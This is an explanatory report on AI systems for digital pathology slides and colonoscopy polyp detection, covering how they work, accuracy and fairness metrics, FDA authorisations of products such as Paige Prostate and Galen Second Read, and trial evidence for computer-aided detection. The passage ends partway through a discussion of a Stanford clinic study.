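# AI in digital pathology and gastrointestinal endoscopy: validation, deployment and equity

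## What do these systems do, and what would make them unfair?

Digital pathology means scanning glass slides of tissue and examining the images on a screen instead of through a microscope. Gastrointestinal endoscopy means inspecting the gut with a camera on a flexible tube, and colonoscopy is endoscopy of the large bowel. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now analyses both kinds of image. On slides, it searches for cancer, grades it, and estimates features that a pathologist cannot judge by eye, such as whether a tumour carries a particular mutation. As the doctor performs a colonoscopy, it marks possible polyps, the growths from which most bowel cancers develop.

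Colorectal cancer alone accounts for about 1.9 million new cases and 900,000 deaths a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* (El-Mosalamy, Balaha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 studies. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) counts over 100 slide-reading tools with approval for clinical use in the United States and the European Union. Patients can be disadvantaged at several points in the process, so this section follows one piece of tissue and one frame of video through it.

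### From biopsy to slide score

The laboratory first soaks the tissue in formalin to preserve its structure, overnight for a surgical specimen. Technicians then remove the water, embed the tissue in paraffin wax, cut sections about four microns thick and mount them on glass. Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, turns cell nuclei purple-blue and most of the rest pink. Laboratories differ slightly at each step, which changes how the image looks.

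A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, a high-resolution picture of the entire slide. *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer* reports that such images can exceed 60,000 by 40,000 pixels. That is 2.4 billion pixels, far more than a standard image network can hold in memory at once, so the software cuts the image into tiles. In the pipeline that Neidlinger and colleagues used, each tile is 224 pixels wide and covers 256 microns of tissue, and an edge-detection step discards blank glass. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that one slide typically yields thousands to tens of thousands of tiles.

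The next step uses a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of slide images without diagnostic labels. For example, developers can train the network to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same tile, or to predict a hidden part of a tile. One leading model, Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, and another, CONCH, on 1.17 million pairs of images and captions. The model turns each tile into a feature vector, a list of between 384 and 1,536 numbers in the models that Neidlinger and colleagues compared. No single number stands for "gland" or "dividing cell", but tiles that look alike in relevant ways tend to get similar lists.

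The last step has to get from thousands of tiles to one answer, and the only label available is usually for the whole slide or the whole patient. Multiple-instance learning handles this. In a common form, a small second network gives tile *i* a weight *a*ᵢ, with all the weights summing to 1, and averages the feature vectors *h*ᵢ accordingly:

*z* = Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

A final layer turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1, such as a probability of cancer. Training adjusts the weighting and the final layer together until the scores fit the slide labels. More complex aggregators let tiles influence each other, but in the benchmark they barely improved on the weighted average.

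This arrangement saves pathologists from outlining tumours by hand, but the training data don't indicate which tiles justify the label. When Neidlinger and colleagues mapped which regions several models weighted, they found pen marks among them. In one German cohort, 90% of the slides they sampled had such marks. The ink did no harm there because it was spread evenly across the diagnostic classes. If pathologists had mostly marked the slides with cancer, a model could have scored well by detecting ink.

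### From video frame to box

In colonoscopy, the camera sends video to a processor, which sends it to a monitor. A computer-aided detection (CADe) unit sits on the cable between the processor and the monitor. The FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, describes a typical unit in a clearance file. The unit passes the original video through with almost no delay and adds green squares around suspected lesions, with a short sound.

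Unlike systems that read slides, AI used during endoscopy must keep up with live video. The video runs at 25 to 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 to 40 milliseconds to process each frame. The experimental system in *PolypSAM-Open* needed about 166 milliseconds, so in live use its overlay would lag about five frames behind and could mark the wrong part of the bowel wall.

Inside the unit, a network extracts features from the frame at several scales so that it can detect both small and large polyps. In the system described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, one branch then adjusts the position of candidate boxes and another estimates the probability that each box contains a polyp. A box appears on the screen if its probability is above 0.5.

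Single frames are noisy, but developers can reduce false alarms by pooling neighbouring frames. *Real-time detection of colon polyps during colonoscopy using deep learning* reports results for two levels of smoothing on 15 complete videos. With smoothing over 13 frames, the algorithm found 45 polyps and raised an average of 19 false alarms per video. With smoothing over 29 frames, the average fell to 9, but the algorithm missed one more polyp.

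CADe marks suspected polyps with a box but does not remove them, so whatever its settings, it helps only if the endoscopist notices the box, believes it is correct and acts on it.

### Four jobs

Most of these systems do one of four jobs, and the evidence for one job says little about the others.

Detection means finding something, such as cancer on a slide or a polyp in a video frame. Characterisation means classifying what is found. On slides, this includes grading a tumour or telling one subtype of lung cancer from another. In endoscopy, it includes optical diagnosis, where the software predicts from the live image whether a polyp is an adenoma (a precancerous growth) or a harmless type, before a pathologist sees it. El-Mosalamy and colleagues rate polyp detection and optical diagnosis as the most clinically mature uses of AI in colorectal cancer, supported by randomised trials.

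In biomarker prediction, a model estimates the result of a molecular test from an ordinary H&E slide. The test might look for microsatellite instability (a failure of DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment) or a mutation in a gene like *BRAF*. Prediction can work because some molecular changes alter how tissue looks. But mutations cluster in particular cancers, so a model that only recognises the organ can appear to detect the mutation. *Pan-Cancer Prediction of Genomic Alterations from H&E Whole-Slide Images* tested five foundation models on 437 routine cases from one centre, covering 26 cancer types, and lists this confounding by tumour type among its limitations.

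Prognosis means predicting the course of the disease, including spread, recurrence and survival. The outcome is often not known for years, and it depends on the patient's treatment as well as on the tumour.

These systems tend to perform better at detection and diagnosis than at predicting survival and treatment response. Ma, Jamdade and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape*, gathered more than 1,400 studies of AI on tissue and cell images. They summarized performance using AUROC, a measure of ranking (explained below) on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.96 for detection and diagnosis and 0.80 for survival and treatment response. They attribute the lower figure to the variety of treatments patients receive.

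The benchmark by Neidlinger and colleagues had much less encouraging results. The researchers trained models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US-led collection of tumour slides and genetic data, and tested them on patients from elsewhere. The best average AUROC was 0.77 for tissue-appearance tasks, 0.73 for biomarkers and 0.63 for prognosis. "Prognosis" here meant whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes or distant organs, not how long patients lived. The tasks differed from those in the 1,400 studies and varied in difficulty; pathologists themselves can disagree considerably on subtypes of stomach cancer, for instance. Still, hospitals should care about results on outside patients rather than results on tasks that researchers chose themselves.

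### Counting errors

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The arithmetic carries over to slides and polyps. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10%, meaning that any woman with an estimated risk of 10% or more counts as high risk, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. From those counts:

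- Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model flags, is 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity, the share of cancer-free patients that it leaves unflagged, is 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 414 of 578, or 72%.
- Negative predictive value, the share of all-clears that are right, is 296 of 316, or 94%.

When a model is used, the doctor and patient know its result but not the true diagnosis. Positive and negative predictive values start from that result, whereas sensitivity and specificity start from the diagnosis. All four measures change with the threshold, and choosing the threshold is a medical decision. A 10% threshold amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that a patient needed.

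AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and for the ovarian model it was 0.91. Because AUROC measures only ranking, dividing every risk estimate by 100 would not change it, even though every woman would then appear to be at very low risk. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the event happens, would reveal that error. The ovarian model was mildly miscalibrated, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model can therefore rank patients equally well within two groups and still understate the risk in one of them, so Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing separate calibration plots for groups where fairness is a concern.

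In endoscopy, measured performance also depends on what is counted. Across 150 videos with 338 polyps, the CADe unit in the FDA file had a sensitivity of 88% per lesion but only 60% per frame. The per-frame figure matters less because a polyp stays in view for many frames and the endoscopist needs only one good alert. The unit also drew boxes on 1.8% of the polyp-free frames, and there were so many of these frames that about a quarter of all frames with a box had no polyp.

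Endoscopists judge their own performance by the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Rex, 2024) summarises US guidance from 2024, which sets a minimum ADR of 35% for patients aged 45 or over. This minimum excludes some patients, including those who come because of a positive stool test, for whom the target is 50%.

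ADR is useful because it is linked to how many cancers appear after an apparently clear examination. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large study found about 3% fewer of these cancers for each extra percentage point of ADR. In the Taiwanese programme described in *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program*, hospitals with a high ADR did 29% of the colonoscopies but accounted for 12% of the later cancers.

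An endoscopist who finds one adenoma and then stops looking carefully does not lower their adenoma detection rate (ADR). More important for fairness, ADR is not a sensitivity, because its denominator is everyone examined rather than everyone with an adenoma. Missed adenomas stay unknown unless someone repeats the examination. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* cites a pooled miss rate of about 26% from studies that did so. If ADR is lower in women than in men, the rate alone cannot show whether women have fewer adenomas or endoscopists miss more of them.

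### What each kind of test can show

Internal testing uses data from the same source as the training data. It can show little more than that a model has learned something beyond the individual patients it trained on. Even showing that takes care, because a model's score on its own training data can be misleading. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, built models of death after injury from samples of various sizes and scored each on its own training data. With small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, when the true figure was about 0.82. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts is a popular fix, but both parts still come from the same hospitals, scanners and patients.

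A model's scores usually drop in external testing, which uses patients from another place or period. In a meta-analysis from a neighbouring field, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled sensitivity was 0.94 in studies with internal test sets and 0.85 in those with external ones. These were different studies of different models, so the gap is only a rough guide. For pathology, the review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* argues for external testing at the level of the individual laboratory and scanner, because staining, section thickness and case mix all affect the errors. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between settings and over time, and think it misleading to call a model "validated" at all.

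In reader studies, pathologists or endoscopists read the same cases with and without the software, or are tested against it. These studies can show whether the software's output changes readers' answers, provided that a reader's first reading of a case does not influence the second. But the readers know they are in a study, the cases often include far more cancer than a normal week's work, and nobody's treatment depends on the result.

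Randomised trials assign real patients to care with or without the tool. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial in five practices, the CADe software ran during every colonoscopy but its boxes appeared on the monitor in only one arm, which isolated the effect of showing them. Bench tests cannot replace this sort of evidence. In *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), both systems had caught every polyp in bench tests, but only the one with fewer false alarms raised ADR in the clinic. Trials seldom enrol enough patients from each group to determine whether the benefit was equal.

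Monitoring a system in use can detect changes that no earlier stage can, such as a new scanner, a changed stain, a software update, a different mix of patients, or staff starting to ignore the alerts. It requires finding out later whether the system was right. For a slide, the pathologist's final report can show this, provided the pathologist did not simply agree with the system. There is no such check for a polyp that both the doctor and the software missed.

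### Two parts of equity, and the trouble with categories

In this report, equity means that a tool performs equally well for all groups of patients it examines, and that patients have equal access to it. A performance gap is a difference between groups in a stated measure, such as sensitivity.

A model can be equally accurate in two groups and still flag a larger share of cancers in one of them, because access to it differs. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity in everyone, but 80% of one group's patients and only 40% of another's attend hospitals that own a slide scanner. The tool then flags 76% of all cancers in the first group and 38% in the second. An audit of the model's accuracy would not reveal this gap. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. Whether the missing flags harm patients depends on how well pathologists detect cancer without the tool.

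Assessing either part of equity requires groups to compare, and studies most often use race. Self-reported race is a social category, given by the patient or taken from a record. The options on the form differ between countries, and sometimes a clerk fills it in. Genetic ancestry is an estimate of where a person's ancestors lived, made by comparing their DNA with that of reference populations. It is expressed as proportions rather than categories. A patient with family from Lagos and one with family from Addis Ababa might tick the same box in an American hospital but differ a good deal genetically, and many people have ancestry from several continents.

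Race and genetic ancestry overlap enough that researchers use them interchangeably, but they shouldn't, because each helps explain different failures. Some tumour mutations are more common in people of certain ancestries. *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, for example, are more frequent in East Asian patients. If a biomarker model fails because of a difference like this, ancestry is the better variable. But race is also correlated with insurance, neighbourhood, how late a cancer is diagnosed and which hospital prepares the slide. If the model fails because a poorly funded laboratory makes poor slides, ancestry won't explain the failure. A gap between racial groups therefore needs an explanation, and the gap itself is not evidence that the cause is biological.

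### One model, two groups

Now suppose that access is equal, the categories are sound, and the model has 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity in every group. Group A and Group B each have 1,000 patients, and 30% of Group A and 10% of Group B have cancer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 300 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 285 | 95 |
| Cancers missed | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 42 | 54 |
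| Correct all-clears | 658 | 846 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 32.7% | 14.9% |
| Positive calls that are right | 87% | 64% |
| Negative calls that are right | 97.8% | 99.4% |

This model is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal positive predictive value, because a flag is wrong about one time in eight in Group A and more than one time in three in Group B. It also doesn't flag the two groups at equal rates, although few people would want a cancer test to do so when cancer is three times as common in Group A. Group B is not worse off on every measure, since its all-clears are more reliable than Group A's.

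Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless it makes the test nearly perfect. The odds that a positive call is right equal the odds of cancer in the group multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity). Here the multiplier is 0.95/0.06, or about 16, for both groups. Group A starts from odds of 3 to 7 and Group B from 1 to 9, so a positive call is more likely to be right in Group A. The odds would be equal only if both groups had the same cancer rate or the test gave no false alarms.

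Reducing Group B's false alarms from 54 to 14, a specificity of 98.4%, would make the predictive values match. With the same model, this requires a stricter threshold for Group B, which misses more of its cancers. The alternative is to relax the threshold for Group A until its flags are as unreliable as Group B's. At unchanged sensitivity, that would mean 162 false alarms instead of 42, and it would help no one. Requiring calibration has a similar effect to requiring equal predictive values. A model calibrated in both groups must give average risks of 30% and 10%, and a single threshold applied to those scores will usually produce different sensitivities.

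Group B has only 100 cancers, so finding 95 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A study can enrol thousands of patients and still fail to detect a serious gap between groups, because the number of cancers in the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison.

Which measure ought to be equal depends, I think, on what a positive call sets in motion.

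If a pathologist rereads every flagged slide, Group B's false alarms add a few minutes of reading. Sensitivity matters most in that case, because a missed cancer may not get a second look. If a hospital starts a drug based on a biomarker call, with no confirmatory test, 36 of every 100 patients treated in Group B get it by mistake, compared with 13 in Group A. Predictive value matters most here, and keeping the confirmatory test would help more than any threshold adjustment.

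## How are pathology systems tested before they reach hospitals?

In the United States, a company needs FDA authorisation before it can sell slide-reading software for diagnosis. The agency later publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision. These summaries are the most detailed public record of how such products perform, but they can appear months after the decision. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI software for finding suspicious areas on prostate biopsy slides, in September 2021 but released the 25-page summary only around March 2022, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Summary of Clinical Effectiveness for PAIGE Prostate Pathology System* (2022).

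### Paige Prostate

A pathologist using Paige Prostate reads the scanned slide and makes a provisional diagnosis before turning on the software. The software labels the slide suspicious or not suspicious. If it labels the slide suspicious, it also marks the single point most likely to be cancer, and the pathologist can look again and change the diagnosis. The software does not grade or measure tumours.

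According to the FDA's summary, the company Paige trained the software on 33,543 slide images from one US hospital, all made with one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. The labels, benign or cancer, came from the pathology reports. Paige then tuned and tested the software on more images, including 10,605 of slides prepared by other laboratories. None of these slides appeared in the studies that supported the application.

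One of those studies tested the software alone, on 728 slides from 728 patients. A cancer slide counted as detected only if the software classified it as suspicious and marked the tumour or a spot close to it. The software did both on 294 of 311 cancer slides, a sensitivity of 94.5%. Of the other 17, it classified nine as benign and marked the wrong place on eight. It correctly classified 392 of 417 benign slides, a specificity of 94.0%.

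Just over half of the slides came from 217 other laboratories around the world. Sensitivity was almost the same on these as on the hospital's own slides, but false alarms were more common, at 8.1% of benign slides against 3.3%. According to the summary, the false alarms were caused by pen marks, blur from uneven tissue thickness and other artefacts, and differences in patients and slide preparation may explain why they were more common on slides from other laboratories.

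In the other main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, 171 with cancer and 356 without. Fourteen were generalists and two were specialists in genitourinary pathology. For each slide, the pathologist recorded an answer without help, then immediately saw the software's output and answered again. The options were cancer, no cancer, or defer, which meant asking for extra stains, further sections or another opinion. Paige counted a deferral as a positive answer.

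With the software, average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. The average pathologist called 18.0 of the 171 cancer slides benign without the software and 5.4 with it. The difference of 12.6 slides is the 7.3% improvement that the FDA publicised, so that figure is a share of cancer slides, not of patients. Most of the slides no longer called benign were deferred rather than diagnosed as cancer. On average, 10.6 slides moved from "no cancer" to "defer" and 2.8 moved to "cancer", while 0.8 moved to "no cancer". Specificity rose only slightly, from 88.4% to 89.5%, which could be chance.

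Doctors typically take 12 to 14 samples from a patient in one biopsy session, and cancer often appears in several, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may still find it on another. Pathologists can also order special stains, which the study did not allow. The FDA's reviewers therefore expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". In its press release, the FDA acknowledged that the study did not evaluate the effect on final diagnoses.

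Two generalists account for a good part of the average gain. Their unaided sensitivities were only 73% and 75%, and they gained 24 and 19 points with the software. Without them, the average gain drops to 5.3 points. The two specialists gained 0.6 and 5.3 points. If this pattern holds in practice, the software would help most in hospitals where generalists read the biopsies, provided those hospitals can get it.

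Some of the gain may also come from looking twice, because the assisted reading came straight after the unaided one. Paige did not include a second unaided reading, which would have shown how large this effect was.

### The conditions for later products

Paige Prostate had no predecessor on the market, so it went through the FDA's De Novo route for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. A De Novo authorisation creates a new class of device and sets conditions, called special controls, that every device in the class must meet. Later makers can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised.

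Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* reprints the special controls in full. They confine the software to an assisting role: the label must describe it as an adjunct and tell pathologists to use it alongside their complete standard evaluation of the slide. They also set requirements for the data:

- The training set must represent the conditions the software is likely to meet in use. The examples include fixation, slide processing, difficult diagnoses, multiple sites and patient demographics.
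- The maker must measure how far results vary between scanners, operators and sites.
- The maker must compare pathologists' performance with and without the software, using enough cases from relevant groups to estimate performance in each group, with confidence intervals.
- The label must describe situations in which the software may do worse, such as poor images or "certain subpopulations".

The third requirement doesn't clearly cover racial groups, though a maker that applied it strictly to them would produce much of the evidence needed to judge whether its product is fair. The regulation's examples of relevant groups include difficult diagnoses, other diseases and scanning characteristics, but not race or ethnicity. Patient demographics are among the breakdowns that the label should summarise, but only "as applicable", and the regulation sets no minimum numbers. The FDA also seems to interpret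 the requirement for training data flexibly, since the requirement lists "multiple sites" but Paige's training slides all came from one hospital.

### Galen Second Read

The Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics was the first to use Paige Prostate as its precedent. The FDA cleared Ibex's Galen Second Read in January 2025, and the company now sells it as Ibex Prostate Detect, as Sava (2025) reported in *FDA Grants 510(k) Clearance to Ibex Prostate Detect AI for Prostate Cancer*. Galen has a narrower use than Paige Prostate because it checks only cases that a pathologist has already called benign. It flags suspicious slides for another look and provides a heat map of the areas that may contain cancer.

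Twelve pathologists at four laboratories read 772 slides, 396 of them positive, with and without Galen. At least two weeks separated the readings, and each pathologist read half of the slides with Galen first. This design protects against memory effects better than Paige's back-to-back readings. According to the FDA's clearance file, sensitivity rose with Galen from 90.5% to 93.9% and specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

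Galen can prompt a pathologist to reconsider a benign call but not a positive one, so specificity could only fall or stay the same. Paige Prostate gives its output on every slide, so it can also resolve a pathologist's doubt. In Paige's study, pathologists each changed an average of nine benign slides from "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the output, and five from "no cancer" to "defer".

If pathologists read 1,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer, and performed as they did in Ibex's study, they would find about 90 of the cancers without Galen and make 80 false positive calls. With Galen, they would find about 3 more cancers and make 29 more false positive calls, or roughly eight for each extra cancer. The share of positive calls that were correct would fall from 53% to 46%. In the study, Galen added nearly equal numbers of correct and false positive readings (41 and 36), but half of the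 slides were positive.

Accepting lower specificity to catch more cancers may still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer delays treatment. A false positive at this stage usually leads to more stains or a colleague's opinion, so the FDA's reviewers considered the loss of specificity manageable. However, Galen's second look corrected only 41 of the 113 readings in which a pathologist had called a positive slide benign.

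Ibex also ran Galen on 347 cases that three centres had reported as benign. Galen flagged 202, and expert pathologists confirmed a positive finding on the flagged slides in 46 of them. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) reports a 13% rate of missed cancers, which matches 46 out of 347. However, the FDA's summary also counts atypical small acinar proliferation (a cluster of suspicious glands that falls short of a cancer diagnosis) as positive, so the rate of definite missed cancers may be lower.

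The 99.6% positive predictive value that the same news item gives for the heat map applies to pixels in the map's hottest colour, on the 27 slides where that colour appeared. The average across the whole coloured area was 31%. Of the flagged cases, 23% were truly positive, which is the more useful figure for a pathologist deciding how seriously to take an alert.

### Why an authorisation names a scanner

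The authorisations for Paige Prostate and Galen cover only the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. The special controls require the label to name the scanner and viewing software, because the maker has only shown how the product performs with that equipment. Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and file format, and software can fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

Rescanning the same glass slide can change the software's result. Paige scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners in one hospital. For six of them, the software raised a false alarm on at least one scanner and gave the correct result on at least one other. It correctly flagged all 35 cancer slides on all three scanners.

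The FDA authorised Hologic's Genius Cervical AI through the De Novo route in January 2024. The software analyses Pap tests, which are samples of loose cells from the cervix rather than slices of tissue. According to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), it picks out 30 cells or clusters for each case and shows them in a gallery, with the abnormal ones first, and a human reviewer makes the diagnosis. The authorised system includes Hologic's own scanner, server and display, so buyers don't have to match the software to a scanner, but they can't use one they already own.

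Adding a scanner to an existing authorisation has usually meant another application. For example, Proscia's platform, which pathologists use to read slides, received clearance with a Hamamatsu scanner in February 2024 and with a Leica scanner only in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026).

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker make agreed changes to a product without applying to the FDA again. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, and the tests each must pass, in its original application, and the FDA approves the plan along with the product. The maker can then add a scanner by running the agreed tests. Proscia's 2026 clearance includes such a plan for further scanners, image formats and displays. Medical Laboratory Observer's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis*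 describes a similar plan for a competing viewer.

A viewer's plan for adding scanners doesn't change what diagnostic software may do. If a hospital's viewer gains approval for a Leica scanner, Galen is still labeled for only the Philips scanner, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for Galen shows no plan for adding others. ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates a patient's long-term risk, does have such a plan.

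Such plans could let hospitals with other equipment use the software, but they make the agreed tests more important, because a test that checks only overall accuracy on the new scanner could miss a drop in accuracy for a small group of patients.

### What is on the US market

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 AI devices the FDA had authorised in pathology and related laboratory fields by April 2026. Most are blood analysers and genetic tests. Only seven read whole-slide images of tissue, and four of those are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. At least two more products have followed. The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast, with a change control plan, on 4 May 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). In August, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported on Leica's Aperio iQC DX, the first cleared AI product for checking the quality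 of slide images.

Leaving aside the old stain-scoring systems and the viewers, the list in late 2026 is short:

| Product | Authorised | Route | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | De Novo | Marks the most suspicious point on a prostate biopsy slide |
| Genius Cervical AI | January 2024 | De Novo | Selects cells from a Pap test for review |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | 510(k) | Rechecks prostate biopsies called benign |
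| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | De Novo | Estimates long-term risk in prostate cancer |
| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | 510(k) | Estimates prognosis in breast cancer |
| Aperio iQC DX | By August 2026 | 510(k) | Finds blur, pen marks, missing tissue and other image faults |

The only products in the United States that search biopsy tissue for cancer are for the prostate. Most of the 100-odd tools that Neidlinger and colleagues counted across the United States and the European Union are therefore presumably sold only in Europe. The same product can also have more approved uses in Europe. Paige Prostate's 2025 European certification, for example, also covers grading and the detection of cancer growing along nerves (Yousfi and Retamero, 2026, *The Landmark Journey of Paige Prostate*).

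Announcements can make the US list of tools authorized for sale look longer than it is. Tempus' *Navigating the New Frontier*, from the company that now owns Paige, lists FDA breakthrough designations for a tool that checks breast cancer patients' lymph nodes and another that covers many cancers. A breakthrough designation gives a maker priority and closer contact with reviewers, but not permission to sell.

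### What the studies leave out

Both companies deliberately chose difficult cases. About half of the cancer slides in each of Paige's two main studies, and about a fifth of the positive cases in Ibex's reader study, had no more than half a millimetre of tumour. This choice is sensible, because a study with too few hard cases couldn't show whether the software catches what pathologists miss. But pathologists miss more cancers in such a set than in routine work, which leaves the software more room to help. The gains of 7.3 and 3.5 points are therefore probably larger per cancer slide than a hospital would see.

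The tests included few poor-quality slides. Paige excluded slides from its reader study if blur, folds or other faults compromised interpretation. Ibex excluded 25 of 798 slides that were out of focus or unreadable. Ibex's Galen software also withholds its score when too much of the tissue is blurred. Withholding a score is safer than giving an unreliable one, but a laboratory that produces many blurred slides would have fewer of its slides checked, and a sensitivity calculated only on readable slides would not reflect this.

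The testing was also less varied than the number of sites suggests. In Paige's standalone study, 217 outside laboratories prepared their own slides, so the study did test variation in cutting and staining. But one hospital received all of those slides and scanned them for the study on a single Philips machine. The laboratories had sent the benign slides there for expert consultation, so these weren't an ordinary sample of their work. Ibex's reader study used slides from four laboratories, three of them in the United States, including two academic centres.

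Ibex trained Galen on slides from more countries than Paige did, but on only 1,312 of them. Europe, the Middle East and Africa supplied 77%, the United States 18% and the Asia-Pacific region 5%. The FDA's summary presents these figures in a table with a column headed "Race", although the rows are regions. It gives no racial breakdown of the training data. For the other datasets, the summaries do give one:

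| Recorded race | Paige: training images | Paige: cancer slides, software alone | Paige: cancer slides, reader study | Galen: positive cases, reader study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,576 (82%) | 251 (81%) | 135 (79%) | 229 (58%) |
| Black | 2,704 (8%) | 26 (8%) | 14 (8%) | 41 (10%) |
| Asian | 1,027 (3%) | 11 (4%) | 8 (5%) | 4 (1%) |
| Unknown | 1,711 (5%) | 9 (3%) | 3 (2%) | 121 (31%) |

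The published summaries for Paige Prostate and Galen report how many patients of each race were in the studies, but not how accurate the software or the pathologists were for each race. Innolitics, however, writes that every submission breaks down performance by subgroup, and gives race as a typical example. The companies may have given the FDA analyses that the summaries omit.

Such analyses could not have settled much. If Paige Prostate had found 25 of the 26 cancers in Black patients, its true sensitivity in that group could still have been between about 81% and 99%. A study needs about 140 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% in one to 85% in the other. If Black patients make up 8% of the total, that requires about 1,750 cancer slides, and Paige used 311. Paige could have included enough Black patients with far fewer than 1,750 slides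 by selecting for them, just as it selected small tumours until they made up half of its cancer slides.

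## Does AI improve colonoscopy outside trials?

Researchers have run more than 40 randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CADe), far more than for any slide-reading product. In most of them, endoscopists found more adenomas with the software. Results from ordinary clinics were much less consistent until 2026, when the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) published a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies. Nobody yet knows whether finding the extra adenomas prevents cancers.

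### What the trials found

The main pooled figures come from a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients, which Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarise in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with CADe and 36.7% without it, an increase of 8 percentage points in the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

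Tandem trials estimate how many adenomas endoscopists miss. Each patient has two examinations in succession, and an adenoma found only in the second counts as missed by the first. In six such studies with about 2,000 patients, the miss rate was 35% without CADe and 16% with it. The true rates are probably higher, since some adenomas are missed both times.

CADe also leads endoscopists to polyps that pose little or no threat, which they usually remove. They found at least one such polyp in 34.0% of patients with the software and 28.8% without it. For every eight extra patients in whom they found an adenoma, they found one of these polyps in about five extra patients. Inspection took half a minute longer on average with CADe.

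The effect on the most dangerous growths is less certain. Advanced adenomas, which measure at least 10 mm or look more abnormal under the microscope, are more likely than small adenomas to become cancer. Sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and hard to see, can also become cancer, by a different route. Endoscopists found an advanced lesion of either kind in 12.7% of patients when they used CADe and 11.5% when they did not. The relative increase was 16% (confidence interval 2% to 32%), so the result only just excludes no effect. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy rose from 0.12 to 0.13, which could be chance.

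Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, pooled the results for each product separately because the algorithms differ. They found no statistically significant effect of any product on advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions. For sessile serrated lesions, however, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a meta-analysis of 48 trials, reports gains of 36% for ENDO-AID and 25% for GI Genius.

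Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, analysed 1,009 people with a positive stool test in a trial at three Italian hospitals. CADe raised ADR from 59.8% to 67.6%, but the share of patients found to have an advanced adenoma was similar, at 20.5% without CADe and 21.3% with it. Experienced endoscopists did all the examinations and may already have been finding nearly every large polyp.

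The pooled gain in ADR may also be an overestimate. Endoscopists usually know whether the software is on, and they may look harder when it is if they know a trial is testing it. Some disappointing trials may have gone unpublished. For both reasons, the methodologists behind the 2025 guidelines rated the certainty of the ADR evidence as low.

### Clinics that saw no gain

Stanford's health system tried GI Genius for three months in 2022. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a deliberately minimal launch, with the maker's standard training, small reminder signs on the monitors, and no discussion of what the researchers hoped to find. Endoscopists used the software in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 40.1% in 619 screening and surveillance examinations, compared with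 41.8% in the same number of earlier examinations by the same endoscopists.

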